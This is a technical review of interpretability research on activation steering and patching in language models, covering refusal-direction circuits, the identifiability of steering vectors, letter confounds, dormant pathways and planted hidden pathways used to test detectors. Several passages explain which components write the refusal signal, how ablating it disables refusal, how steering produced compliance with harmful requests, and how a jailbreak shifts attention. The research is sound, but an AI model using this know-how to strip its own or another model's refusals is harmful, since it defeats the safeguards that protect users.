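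A circuit found with one vector also worked for vectors that had played no part in finding it, which is the kind of successful prediction an explanation should make. But the vectors were less independent than they seem. The researchers applied all of them at the layer that worked best for difference in means. To train the other two, they also needed examples of the model complying with harmful requests, which they produced by steering it with the difference-in-means vector. The learned vectors may therefore reproduce that vector's effect. A stricter test would use vectors trained on replies from another source and applied at other layers.

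### What the vector does to attention

An attention head's scores determine how much weight it gives each earlier token, and its values are the information it takes from them. Cheng and colleagues froze each at its unsteered level while steering everything else, and measured how much of the steering effect disappeared. The figures are averages over harmful and harmless prompts in the three models.

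| Intervention during steering | Loss of steering effect |
|---|---|
| Freeze attention scores | 8.83% |
| Freeze attention values | 64% |
| Remove only the vector's direct contribution to the values | 47% |
| Remove the vector's direct contribution to the MLP layers | 45% |

Steering thus works mainly by changing what the heads carry, with little effect on where they look. The form of the intervention makes this likely in advance. A head's output depends on a weighted average over tokens, in which the weights add up to 1. If steering adds the same vector s to every token, then, leaving aside the rescaling that precedes each attention layer,

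w₁(h₁ + s) + w₂(h₂ + s) + … = (w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …) + s

Each head receives s whatever its attention weights are. It multiplies s by its own fixed matrices and writes the result to the residual stream. For a given s, the prompt can change the size of this contribution but not its direction.

Cheng and colleagues read these contributions with the logit lens. For all three steering vectors, the top words from one head in Gemma were synonyms of "forbidden", such as "prohibition" and "forbidding". The vector from next-token prediction looked meaningless when they read it directly, but several of its contributions through the heads looked meaningful. This is weaker evidence than the freezing experiments because they show only selected words from the top 20 for each head.

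An ordinary harmful request is harmful because of a few particular words, and some component has to move information from those words to the place where the reply begins. Attention scores should matter a great deal for this step. In the jailbreak that Arditi and colleagues studied, the refusal signal fell when the attention of eight heads shifted away from the request. Steering adds the signal at every token, which makes the step unnecessary, so it is quite possible that attention scores hardly matter for steered refusal but are essential when the model refuses without steering. Cheng and colleagues could therefore be right about how the vector works without having explained why the model normally refuses.

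### Tracing the direction back to its sources

Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, investigated which attention and MLP layers write the refusal direction into the residual stream. They removed the direction from the outputs of individual layers rather than from the whole residual stream, then dropped layers from the set one at a time as long as the effect on refusal held up. In four models with up to 24 billion parameters, removing the direction from 28–48% of the components was enough to reproduce 88–101% of the full effect.

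The components that Siu and colleagues dropped should have little effect by themselves. They had 2% of the full effect in Gemma 2 2B and 3% in Phi-4 Mini, but 18% in Mistral Small 3.2 and 35% in Qwen 3 4B, so the signal in the last two models seems to have some backup. Siu and colleagues also found that ablation can do much more damage than Arditi and colleagues observed. Removing the direction from every component of Phi-4 Mini lowered its score by 22 points on the general knowledge test and 28 points on the arithmetic test, so in that model the direction carries something besides refusal.

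They also measured what each component writes when nobody is steering. Since the residual stream is a sum, each component's share of the direction r is easy to define:

share = (average output on harmful prompts − average output on harmless prompts) · r / ‖r‖²

The shares of all the components before the intervention add up to 1. Attention layers had the largest individual shares in all four models, while the MLP shares were smaller and more spread out. In Qwen 3 4B, two MLP layers wrote against the direction. The components that were enough to control refusal accounted for only 50–63% of the direction. Perhaps a model stops refusing once the projection has fallen far enough. If so, some of the components that produce the signal could be enough to control refusal.

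Other studies of unsteered models reach somewhat different results. *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) concludes that MLP layers late in the network generate the refusal signals. This may be compatible with the finding of Siu and colleagues, who considered only components before the layer where they intervened. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026), researchers patched activations between 40 pairs of malicious and benign prompts. The effect on refusal started at the harmful word, such as "bomb", and was strongest in the middle layers at the tokens immediately after it. The effect had weakened by the end of the prompt, where researchers usually compute the refusal direction, so a direction computed there may capture the outcome of the refusal process better than the process itself.

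### Steered and unaided refusal

The largest gap in the account of the steered circuit is what the MLP layers compute. Cheng and colleagues did not examine this, although MLPs appear throughout the circuits and removing the vector's direct contribution to them reduces the effect by 45%. We know roughly what attention heads do with the vector because the operation on the values is nearly linear. MLPs are nonlinear, so their response to the vector depends on what else is in the activation. The account also covers only one steered layer per model, and a vector added earlier would pass through more components and might take another route. The researchers acknowledge that some of their findings may be unique to refusal.

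The steered circuit may not be the one a model uses when it refuses without steering. Cheng and colleagues found their circuits by comparing steered with unsteered runs, using only prompts on which steering had succeeded. This method identifies the connections that carry the vector's effect. Some of them may play no part in refusing an ordinary harmful request, and the circuit may omit connections that carry information from the harmful words. Steering can also work through pathways that a model does not normally use.

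One could test this by running the same search without steering, on pairs of harmful and harmless prompts that differ in as few words as possible, and comparing the circuits from the steered layer onwards. If the account of steering also explains natural refusal, the circuits found with and without steering should overlap about as much as the circuits of the three vectors did. Freezing the shared connections at their values for the harmless prompt should also make the model answer the harmful one, while freezing the same number of other connections should not. Chains of thought and personas would need separate tests, since both can change whether a model refuses after it has read the request.

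*How Alignment Routes* (2026) starts with unsteered models and looks for attention heads that turn recognized content into a response required by the developer's policy. The researchers swapped activations between runs to find heads that might trigger the response, then disabled those heads to see whether the contributions of later heads changed. They did the full analysis in three architectures and screened nine other models. Unlike steering, this method establishes which later parts of the unsteered model depend on earlier ones. But it covers one stage between recognizing content and responding to it, and the researchers say they have not found where a general refusal direction originates.

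## Different steering vectors with the same effect

The three refusal vectors that Cheng and colleagues traced pointed in quite different directions but worked through mostly the same connections. In *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue that when several vectors have the same effect, steering alone can't show which one is the direction the model itself uses. For any steering vector, infinitely many others point elsewhere and change the model's output in the same way. A vector's effect on behavior therefore doesn't show what the vector represents.

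### The null-space argument

Suppose we add αv to an activation h. If the change is small, the model's raw scores for the next word respond almost linearly:

output(h + αv) ≈ output(h) + αJv

J, the Jacobian, is a table of rates of change. It has a row for every word in the vocabulary and a column for every dimension of the activation, and each entry gives the rate at which that word's score rises with that dimension. The vectors n for which Jn = 0 form the null space of J. Adding one of them to v makes no difference, to first order:

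J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

Any multiple of n is also in the null space, so a single such vector is enough to produce infinitely many substitutes for v.

Suppose an activation has three dimensions and the model has a single output, h₁ + h₂, so that J = (1, 1, 0). Adding v = (1, 1, 0) to the activation raises the output by 2, and so does adding v′ = (2, 0, 5). Their difference, v′ − v = (1, −1, 5), is in the null space of J because 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. The cosine similarity between v and v′ is 2/(√2 × √29), or about 0.26.

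The output changes only with movement along (1, 1, 0), and both vectors have the same projection onto that line, (1, 1, 0). Every vector that raises the output by 2 is the sum of this projection and a remainder that doesn't affect the output. Steering can therefore identify the part of a vector that affects the output, and someone who could compute J could remove the remainder.

But this part need not be what the model normally writes. Its earlier layers might write (1, 1, 0) or (2, 0, 5), and the output would be the same. We could find out which by recording activations. If they never vary along the third dimension on ordinary prompts, the model does not write (2, 0, 5), even if that vector steers well. Venkatesh and Kurapath define two vectors as equivalent if they lead to the same outputs. This definition leaves out recorded activations, which anyone who can steer a model can also collect.

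They name extra assumptions that could single out one vector, such as that it has few nonzero entries or that it must work in many contexts. They did not test whether these assumptions work in a real model. The first one doesn't help in the example, because (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0) each have one nonzero entry and both raise the output by 2.

It is also unclear how large the null space of a real model is. The vocabulary has tens of thousands of words and the activation only a few thousand dimensions, so J has many more rows than columns and need not have a null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that J has a very large approximate null space. They recorded activations on 200 prompts and found that these varied appreciably along only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions in a Llama model and 116 to 139 of 2,048 in a Qwen model. This measures how activations vary, whereas the null space depends on how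 the output responds to changes in them. Steering along a direction in which activations never vary might still have a strong effect. Also, 200 activations can vary along at most 199 dimensions, so the method would have classed over 90% of the dimensions in both models as unused regardless of how the models worked. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they have not verified that the unused dimensions coincide with the null space.

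So the mathematics is right, and it is very plausible that many directions have little effect. We need experiments to find out how different two vectors can be while still steering a real model in the same way.

### Adding a random vector

The two researchers steered Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B at a middle layer for five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They made each vector by difference in means, using contrasts such as a professional email about the last quarter and a text message to a friend about it. They then had the model write with the original vector and with the same vector plus a random perpendicular one, and compared how strongly the texts showed the trait. They measured this with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

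Most of the differences were small, even when the prompts changed in topic or genre. For truthfulness and agreeableness, though, d reached about 0.7 on prompts like those used to make the vectors. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to the higher variance of the classifier scores for these traits. But d has the standard deviation in its denominator, so higher variance should make it smaller.

The small differences are weak evidence for their conclusion, because we would also expect them if the model had exactly one formality direction. If v is that direction, a perpendicular addition doesn't change the projection on it, so the text should stay as formal as before. If the true direction is slightly different from v, a random addition still hardly matters, because it will be almost perpendicular to that direction too. The additions in the main comparison had length one, which would turn a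 steering vector of length 10 by less than 6 degrees.

In another test, they added perpendicular vectors as long as the steering vector and measured how far the next-word scores moved. These vectors may have left the trait unchanged, but they moved the scores 54–105% as far as steering had. Vectors in the null space would not have moved the scores at all.

Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that the scores moved even further when they replaced the steering vector v with a random vector r than when they added r to v. This is largely because replacing v is a bigger change. If v and r are perpendicular and equally long, replacing v with r changes the vector by √2 times as much as adding r does. In a model that was equally sensitive to every direction, adding r would therefore move the scores 1/√2, or 0.71, times as far as replacing v. The five ratios for Qwen are between 0.67 and 0.73. Those for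 Llama are lower, from 0.47 to 0.68, as we would expect, since steering moved Llama's scores more than a random vector did.

We also need to know how much the original vector changed the model's behavior. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* reports in its abstract that the altered vectors reached 95–100% of the original's efficacy. That is impressive if efficacy means the change from the unsteered model, but less so if it means the final score. For example, if a model scored 0.60 for formality without steering, 0.62 with v and 0.60 with the altered vector, the altered vector would keep 97% of the score while having no effect. The paper does state that steering reliably shifted behavior in the intended direction, but we can call two steered models equivalent only if they differ much less from each other than from the unsteered one.

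The same doubt applies to their most striking result. They made vectors for the same trait by different methods. The vectors had similar effects, but the cosines between them ranged from −0.54 to +0.32. One of the methods was principal component analysis, which finds the line along which activations vary most but doesn't determine which direction along it is positive. So a cosine of −0.54 might mean only that one vector needs its sign reversed. But a vector with the wrong sign should shift the trait in the wrong direction. If it doesn't, perhaps neither vector changes the trait much.

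The null-space argument allows for another explanation. In the example above, (1, 1, 5) and (1, 1, −5) both raise the output by 2, although their cosine is −0.85. The third component makes up nearly all of each vector's length but has no effect on the output. Reversing both vectors could test this explanation. If they are equivalent, both reversed vectors should lower the trait by the same amount. If their effects are simply weak, reversing them should make little difference.

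Vectors built from different data are better evidence that the directions can vary. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compares seven types of prompt for making vectors for the same behavior in Llama 2 7B. The paper reports that the resulting vectors had distinct directions but performed similarly on average, and tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. Here too, the average hides failures on individual answers, which vectors from all seven prompt types often moved the wrong way.

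### Random and shuffled directions

The choice of vector still matters. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters towards and away from seven behaviors, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. Raj chose the layer and strength on one set of questions, then tested the vectors with those settings on new questions. On average, the probability of the intended answer rose by 0.124, almost exactly as much as on the questions used to choose the settings.

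Raj compared each of the 109 interventions with 20 vectors of each of three kinds. The first kind were random vectors of the same length as the learned vector. Raj made the second kind by repeating the difference-in-means calculation after swapping the two answers in about half of the pairs, chosen at random. The third kind were random vectors scaled to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the learned vector did.

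| Vector | Average gain | Interventions above the 97.5th percentile of this control |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 0.124 | |
| Random, same length | 0.001 | 105 of 109 |
| Shuffled answers | about 0.001 | 79 of 109 |
| Random, same disturbance | about 0.003 | 92 of 109 |

The last column is more informative than the averages because random vectors push some answers up and others down, so their average effect would be near zero even if each had a large effect. The learned vectors did better than nearly all the random vectors of the same length, so the effect depends on the vector's direction.

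The shuffled vectors did worse than the learned ones in fewer cases, possibly because they are not really random. Suppose every pair of answers gives the same difference d. After shuffling, the average is a positive or negative multiple of d, and rescaling it to the original length gives d or −d. When the differences are similar across pairs, this control mostly tests whether the vector has the right sign.

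These results are compatible with the null-space argument. In the earlier example, a vector has to contain some of (1, 1, 0) to have any effect, but it can also contain anything else. A random vector in thousands of dimensions contains very little of any given direction, so it should have little effect. Raj also warns that an effect specific to the learned direction does not make that direction a unique mechanistic representation of the behavior.

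The angle between two vectors also doesn't reveal much about their effects. For every ordered pair of behaviors, at seven depths in each model, Raj steered with the vector for one behavior and measured the effect on the other. The rank correlation between the cosine of the two vectors and the effect was 0.29. It fell to 0.04 when Raj used the absolute values of the cosine and the effect.

Raj also had the models write free text, which a language model then scored from 0 to 4. For sycophancy, the average score was 1.35 when steering away from the behavior, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 when steering towards it. For hallucination, the average rose from 1.86 without steering to about 2.08 when steering in either direction. The null space cannot explain why these opposite vectors had the same effect, because J(−v) = −Jv. Steering in either direction probably disturbed the model enough to cause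 more errors.

Two vectors may also have the same effect on the measured behavior but different effects on other behavior. Raj limited how much vectors could lower scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning. Vectors chosen with a limit of three percentage points still lowered school arithmetic scores by an average of 10 points. The confidence intervals for individual interventions were wide, and only 14 of the 56 clearly showed a loss.

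### Steering towards a letter

Even when a learned vector works much better than random ones, it may not have the effect the researcher intended. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied questions about whether a behavior is taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. When the steering vectors were made, A always stood for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. A vector that steers the model toward "expected" might therefore be steering it toward that judgment or just toward the letter C.

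They kept the vectors fixed and changed what the letters stood for. If A now means expected, a vector for the judgment should favor A, while a vector for the letter should still favor C. The table shows the change in the gap between the log-likelihoods of two answers, averaged over four models, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length. A change of 3 multiplies the ratio of the two answers' probabilities by about 20.

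| Meaning of A, B, C | Effect on the original letters | Effect on the original meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

The second and third rows most clearly separate the vectors' effect on letters from their effect on judgments, because every letter has a new meaning in those rows. The vectors still pushed strongly toward the old letters and slightly against the judgments they were supposed to promote. In the last three rows, one letter keeps its meaning, so the two effects partly overlap.

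Gao and colleagues then looked for the part of the vector responsible for its effect on the letters. For each pair of letters, they computed the gradient of the difference between the two letters' scores, which is the direction in activation space that increases this difference fastest. At most 16 directions captured most of these gradients. The part of the steering vector along these directions made up 15.4% of its squared length but produced 96.3% of its effect. The rest of the vector produced 1.0%.

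This is much better evidence of idle components than Venkatesh and Kurapath's count of dimensions, because it is based on how an actual output responds. It also shows how far apart equivalent vectors could be, since two vectors that shared this active part but were otherwise unrelated would have a cosine of only 0.15. But the shared part here concerns letters, so finding what such vectors have in common would not lead us to a representation of social norms.

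The result depends on where researchers take the vector from. When Gao and colleagues computed it at the end of the scenario, before the model had read the answer options, the effect on the letters fell by 98%. The effect was also much weaker halfway through the network than three quarters of the way through, where they did most of their steering.

The Qwen model, however, followed the meaning more than the letter when the researchers also varied the order of the options and replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or with numbers. On Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of moral judgments, the average effect followed the meaning under all five reassignments. The task may not explain this, because the researchers steered at middle layers for this dataset, and the vectors for social norms did not favor letters over meanings at middle depth either.

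A similar problem can arise when the answers are not letters. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines models that often answer "entailment" when one statement contradicts another. A vector that contrasts successes with failures on these items is almost the same as one that contrasts the two labels, so it will improve the score on contradictions by making the model say "contradiction" more often. The paper therefore recommends also testing on rules the model already handles correctly, because a vector that repaired the model's reasoning should do no harm there. With one version of the vector, accuracy on entailments fell to 44.2%.

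Neither case shows that all steering of multiple-choice answers works this way. In Raj's tests, the letter that matched the behavior varied between questions, so a vector that only favored A would have gained little on average. Researchers can largely avoid the problem by balancing the labels when they make the vector and changing them when they test it.

### Predicting where steering will work

Bhattarai and Alhanai's signal-to-noise ratio predicts quite well whether a steering vector will work, which may matter more to an engineer than what the vector represents. To study why, they built artificial activations from a known feature direction plus other features that acted as noise, then computed the difference in means. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the result matched the true direction. They suggest that steering works in real models to the extent that the vector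 matches the true direction of the behavior, though they point out that a third factor could be responsible for both. The suggestion also assumes that the behavior has a true direction. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) uses separation along the steering direction to reduce the number of layers and strengths an engineer has to try.

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) measured how often the logit lens gave the right next word at each layer. Across 24 pairs of contrasting answers with similar prompts, the best accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest effect of steering, in five models. For instance, continents were easy to read this way and easy to steer, but whether a number is odd or even was neither.

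Billa explains this by noting that the model's output weights act almost linearly on the sum of activation and steering vector. If the weights convert the vector into a higher score for the intended word, steering will favor that word. So the predictor and the effect largely measure the same thing, which is how the output weights convert a layer's activations into word scores. The logit lens can miss information in the activations. In Gemma 2 2B, it got only 28% of geography questions right, although a small trained network could recover the answers perfectly from the same activations.

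Measurements on Gemma 2 2B predicted which concepts Billa could steer in Llama 8B, with a rank correlation of 0.88. Billa also used the method to choose a layer for changing answers from London to Paris. Steering at that layer worked in two models, while steering at the middle layer, the usual choice, had no effect in either. On a more varied set of five kinds of task, however, the correlation across concepts was only 0.18 and not significant. Billa attributes this to differences in the number of possible answers and the form of the prompts, but an engineer choosing among real behaviors will usually face such differences.

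By the standard of new prediction, Billa's method supports a claim about control, namely that steering works where the output weights can already decode the answer. It does not support a claim about how the model arrives at the answer, because the prediction doesn't depend on that. The signal-to-noise ratio has the same limit. A vector for the letter C could separate two sets of activations cleanly and steer reliably without showing how the model chose C.

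In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) suspect that many directions said to represent correctness or safety instead track the probability the model already assigns to each answer. The two are easy to confuse because models usually assign higher probabilities to right answers than to wrong ones. To separate them, the researchers trained classifiers only on pairs of wrong answers, to pick the one to which the model gave a higher probability. On new science questions, the classifier for Qwen2.5 7B scored the right answer highest 78% of the time, compared with 50% for a baseline that chose the answer with the highest average log-probability per token.

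If they are right, adding a "correctness" vector should favor whichever answer the model already prefers, even a wrong one, whereas a vector that represents correctness should always favor the right answer. Yu and colleagues tested this in Gemma 3 4B on questions about social bias and safety. They made the vector by subtracting the average activation for wrong answers from the average for right ones. Adding it favored the answer the model initially preferred, whether that answer was right or wrong.

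This is a risky prediction, and the ordinary reading of the vector leads to the wrong one. The steering test covers only one small model and two sets of multiple-choice questions, and the hypothesis doesn't specify which components compute the preference or act on it. The hypothesis is still a better account of what the vector does than the ordinary reading, and an engineer can use it to predict when steering will have the opposite of the intended effect.

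## Interventions that mislead about the model's normal computation

Researchers can relabel the answers to find out whether a vector favors the letter C instead of having the effect they intended. It is harder to notice when an intervention has the intended effect through a mechanism the model never uses on its own. More behavioral tests of the same kind won't reveal this, because the model behaves as predicted.

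### A dormant pathway in three numbers

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A network copies its input x to its output. It first computes the activation h = (x, 0, x), and then

output = 2h₂ + h₃

The input reaches the output through h₃. The first number, h₁, also carries the input but does not affect the output. The second, h₂, would strongly affect the output if it changed, but it is 0 for every input. Makelov and colleagues call h₁ causally disconnected and h₂ dormant.

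Activation patching can replace only the part of an activation that lies along a direction v of length one:

patched = target + ((source − target)·v)v

The input −1 gives the target activation (−1, 0, −1), and the input 1 gives the source activation (1, 0, 1). Let v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The source minus the target is (2, 0, 2), whose projection on v is √2, so the patch adds √2v = (1, 1, 0) to the target. The patched activation is (0, 1, −1), and the output is 2 × 1 − 1 = 1. The patch flips the output from −1 to 1, as patching h₃ would.

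The direction (1, 1, 0) doesn't involve h₃, which still holds the old value after the patch, but someone who saw only the outputs would conclude that the network carries x along that direction. The patch worked because h₁ differs between the two inputs, h₂ can influence the output, and the direction combines them. Patching either one alone would leave the output unchanged, because the output doesn't depend on h₁ and h₂ is 0 for both inputs. The patch therefore creates the variable it appears to reveal, unlike the experiments Hacking described, in which physicists sprayed electrons that already existed.

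### Do real models contain such pathways?

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small. They used the task from the 2022 circuit work, in which the model completes a sentence about Mary and John with the name that appears only once. In that circuit, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups and seemed to contribute little.

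They searched for the signal with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find the direction along which patching best produces the intended output. They ran DAS on the MLP's hidden neurons and on the residual stream just after layer 8. The table shows how much each patch reduced the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names. A reduction above 100% means that the model, on average, scores the wrong name higher.

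| What the patch replaced | In the MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activity cannot affect anything later. Most of the patch's effect depended on variation in those dimensions. The one direction also did far more than the whole activation that contains it, which is what we would expect if the patch had separated things that normally cancel or lie idle. In the residual stream, the three patches had similar effects. (No part of the residual stream is disconnected from everything later, so there the researchers removed the part that three name-copying heads cannot read.)

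When the MLP's weights were replaced with random numbers, the search still found a direction that changed the answer scores, and the effect was even stronger. Random weights contain no learned information about names, so a successful search in the trained MLP is little evidence that the MLP plays a part in the task.

Makelov and colleagues expect to find such directions in most MLP layers between a component that writes a feature and one that reads it. The MLP takes its input from the residual stream, so its hidden activity will usually vary with the feature along some direction. Its output weights can write in any direction, so there is also a direction in the hidden activity that would write the feature. The search only has to add these two hidden directions together.

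In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, agreed that this geometry is common but rejected the word "illusion". They argued that activations naturally vary in directions the next layer ignores, so even a faithful direction may have a disconnected part. In the three-number network, the faithful direction is (0, 0, 1). Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that vector moves the output only from −1 to −0.6. The test would therefore reject the direction the network uses.

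This objection depends on the vector's length. Makelov and colleagues rescaled the remaining vector to length one, and with that change the patch moves the output all the way to +1. Wu and colleagues mention the rescaling but think it would increase the discrepancy. In this network, rescaling removes the discrepancy, but the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 then also passes the test, because removing its disconnected part leaves the same line. A single output number depends on only one line in the activation space, so neither version of the test can distinguish the two directions here, and the evidence has to come from real models.

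Wu and colleagues considered that evidence weak because the MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regarded as a failure to find anything. They noted that the score gap can halve while the model's probability for the right name falls only from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components usually share a signal, so one that consistently shifts half of the gap matters even if it rarely changes the answer. Wu and colleagues also criticized a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, because it fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may not represent anything that applies to other facts.

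The two teams disagree more about what to call the result than about how the model works. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, patching changed the answer in 70% of cases in the residual stream and in 4% of cases in the MLP, close to the original results. Neither team thinks the MLP direction shows how GPT-2 normally keeps track of the names. Their dispute doesn't settle how often a patch that changes the answer does so through a dormant pathway.

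### Leaving the natural distribution

No input to the network produces the patched activation (0, 1, −1). It lies outside the natural distribution, the range of internal states a model reaches on ordinary inputs without intervention. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that interventions commonly produce such activations.

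Suppose a network's natural activations fill a disk of radius 1. If we take the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which is √2 from the center and outside the disk. Swapping coordinates can produce a point outside any shape except a box aligned with the axes. Grant and colleagues also found that three methods measurably moved activations in real models away from the natural distribution: adding a difference in means, rewriting activations with a sparse autoencoder, and DAS.

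Many of these departures from normal activations are harmless, for instance when they lie in a null space. A departure can also be harmless when it changes a variable that affects later layers only through its sign. A patch may give that variable a value that never occurs alongside the rest of the activation, but the later computation is the same if the sign is right.

Others are harmful. Grant and colleagues construct a circuit with three units:

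- unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The circuit assigns an activation to class A if any unit is above zero. The natural activations for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0), which turns on unit 1, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which turns on unit 2. Those for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which turn on no units. None of these four activations turns on unit 3.

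The difference in means between A and B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the second class B activation turns on unit 1, which the circuit also uses for natural members of A. Adding it to the first class B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which turns on only unit 3. Both interventions produce the answer A, but the circuit does not normally use unit 3. Grant and colleagues call the route through unit 3 a hidden pathway.

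The vector in this example is exactly as large as the natural difference, like the one Arditi and colleagues added to induce refusals. Keeping a vector to its natural size avoids the gross distortion that Shih and colleagues found, but the vector may still change the model's behavior through computation the model doesn't normally use.

A patch can also activate a hidden pathway that changes the model's behavior only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the circuit with a third class, C, and a number that represents context. After the patch, the circuit outputs A as intended when the context number is below 0.75, but outputs C above that. Without the patch, no context number below 1 could produce C. A researcher who tested the patch only at low context numbers would miss the switch to C, which matters even if they claim only to control the model's behavior.

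Grant and colleagues generally judge harm relative to the claim being made. Turning B answers into A answers through unit 3 is harmless if the claim is only that a vector can do this, but it's a problem if the claim is that the model itself uses unit 3 to tell A from B.

Grant and colleagues partly address this by adding a penalty to DAS that pushes each patched activation toward the average of natural activations with the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty brought the activations closer to the natural distribution without making the patches less successful. In small synthetic tasks, it also helped the directions transfer to classes left out of training. But the penalty reduces both harmless and harmful departures from the natural distribution, and Grant and colleagues had no general way to tell them apart.

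### Planting false routes to test the detectors

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, made the problem testable by building hidden pathways into the language models GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. In one of their two main tasks, the model chooses "is" or "are" after a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet". In the other, it chooses "he" or "she" after "The king from Paris said that".

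Each planted unit computes

a = max(0, u·x − b)

where x is the input to a later MLP layer and u is a chosen direction. Liu and Chen set b slightly above the highest value of u·x on any of their prompts. The unit therefore stays silent on all of them, and the model answers as before. An intervention that pushes x far enough along u turns the unit on, which then pushes the model towards one answer.

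Liu and Chen planted 24 units at a time and varied where the output went. Some were new units that wrote directly to the answer. Others drove one existing neuron or spread their effect over 64. In the hardest version, the effect was spread over 128 neurons, and each neuron stayed within its natural range, so only the combination of values was unnatural.

They could switch the planted units off to check whether an intervention depended on them. They counted an intervention as a false success if it produced the intended answer with the units on but not with them off. They ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations, including full patches, differences in means at various strengths, and several forms of DAS.

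Distance from natural activations did not reliably distinguish false successes from genuine ones in Liu and Chen's tests. They scored each distance measure by the chance that a random false success gets a higher value than a random genuine one, so guessing scores 0.5. Distance to the nearest natural activation scored 0.21 to 0.46 on the pronoun task, which is worse than guessing, and its best score on either task was 0.62. A method that Grant and colleagues had proposed sometimes did better, but its scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.87.

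False successes were therefore often closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small push can change the decision through a hidden pathway, whereas a genuine success often needs a larger push. This may be partly because the pathways they built are quite sensitive and turn on just beyond the natural range. A naturally occurring hidden pathway might need a much larger push. Still, the result shows that a short distance from natural activations doesn't prove that an intervention worked through a genuine route.

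Their own test looks at what happens after the intervention. For each answer, they record the range of every later MLP neuron on ordinary prompts that lead to that answer. They then repeat the intervention while holding the neurons within those ranges, and measure how much of the model's preference for its answer disappears:

hidden-pathway contribution = (preference − preference with neurons held in range) / typical natural preference

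Here "preference" is the gap between the two answers' raw scores, and a negative result counts as zero. Suppose an intervention gives the new answer a lead of 4, which falls to 1 when the neurons are held in range. If the typical natural lead is 2.5, the contribution is (4 − 1)/2.5 = 1.2. The test doesn't require knowing where the hidden pathway is.

A second version first moves each later layer's activity towards nearby natural patterns, to try to catch unnatural combinations. The table gives the range of scores across the four models and two tasks.

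| Test | Single neurons leave their range | All neurons stay in range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Holding neurons in range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Moving towards natural patterns first | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

The high scores in the middle column are less impressive than they look because the new units' natural range is just zero, so holding neurons in range switches the pathway off, which is nearly how Liu and Chen defined a false success. They describe these cases as a sanity check. The last column is the real test, and its results are mixed. The second version scored 0.73 to 0.85 on both Pythia models and on the verb task in Qwen, but close to chance on pronouns in Qwen (0.48) and GPT-2 (0.57).

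The experiments also show how often DAS relies on a shortcut when one is available. Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with planted pathways that were visible in single neurons. On the pronoun task, 81–100% of its successes relied mainly on those pathways. On the verb task, where the natural signal is stronger, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47–76% in Qwen. Even directions that DAS had learned on the unmodified model could activate the pathways when applied at up to four times the normal strength.

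In GPT-2, they largely prevented this by penalizing unnatural activity in later layers during the search. On pronouns, the share of successes that relied on planted pathways fell from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty failed when they kept the search out of the part of the activation that carried the genuine signal. Fewer interventions then succeeded, but at least 92% of the successes still used the planted pathways.

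### What the test found in unmodified models

Liu and Chen also ran their test on the four models without planted units, because planted pathways can't show how common natural ones are. They counted a success as suspect if its hidden-pathway contribution was above 1. Full patches, differences in means and ordinary DAS produced almost no suspect successes. The highest share for any combination of method, model and task was 0.8%, in GPT-2, and Qwen had none.

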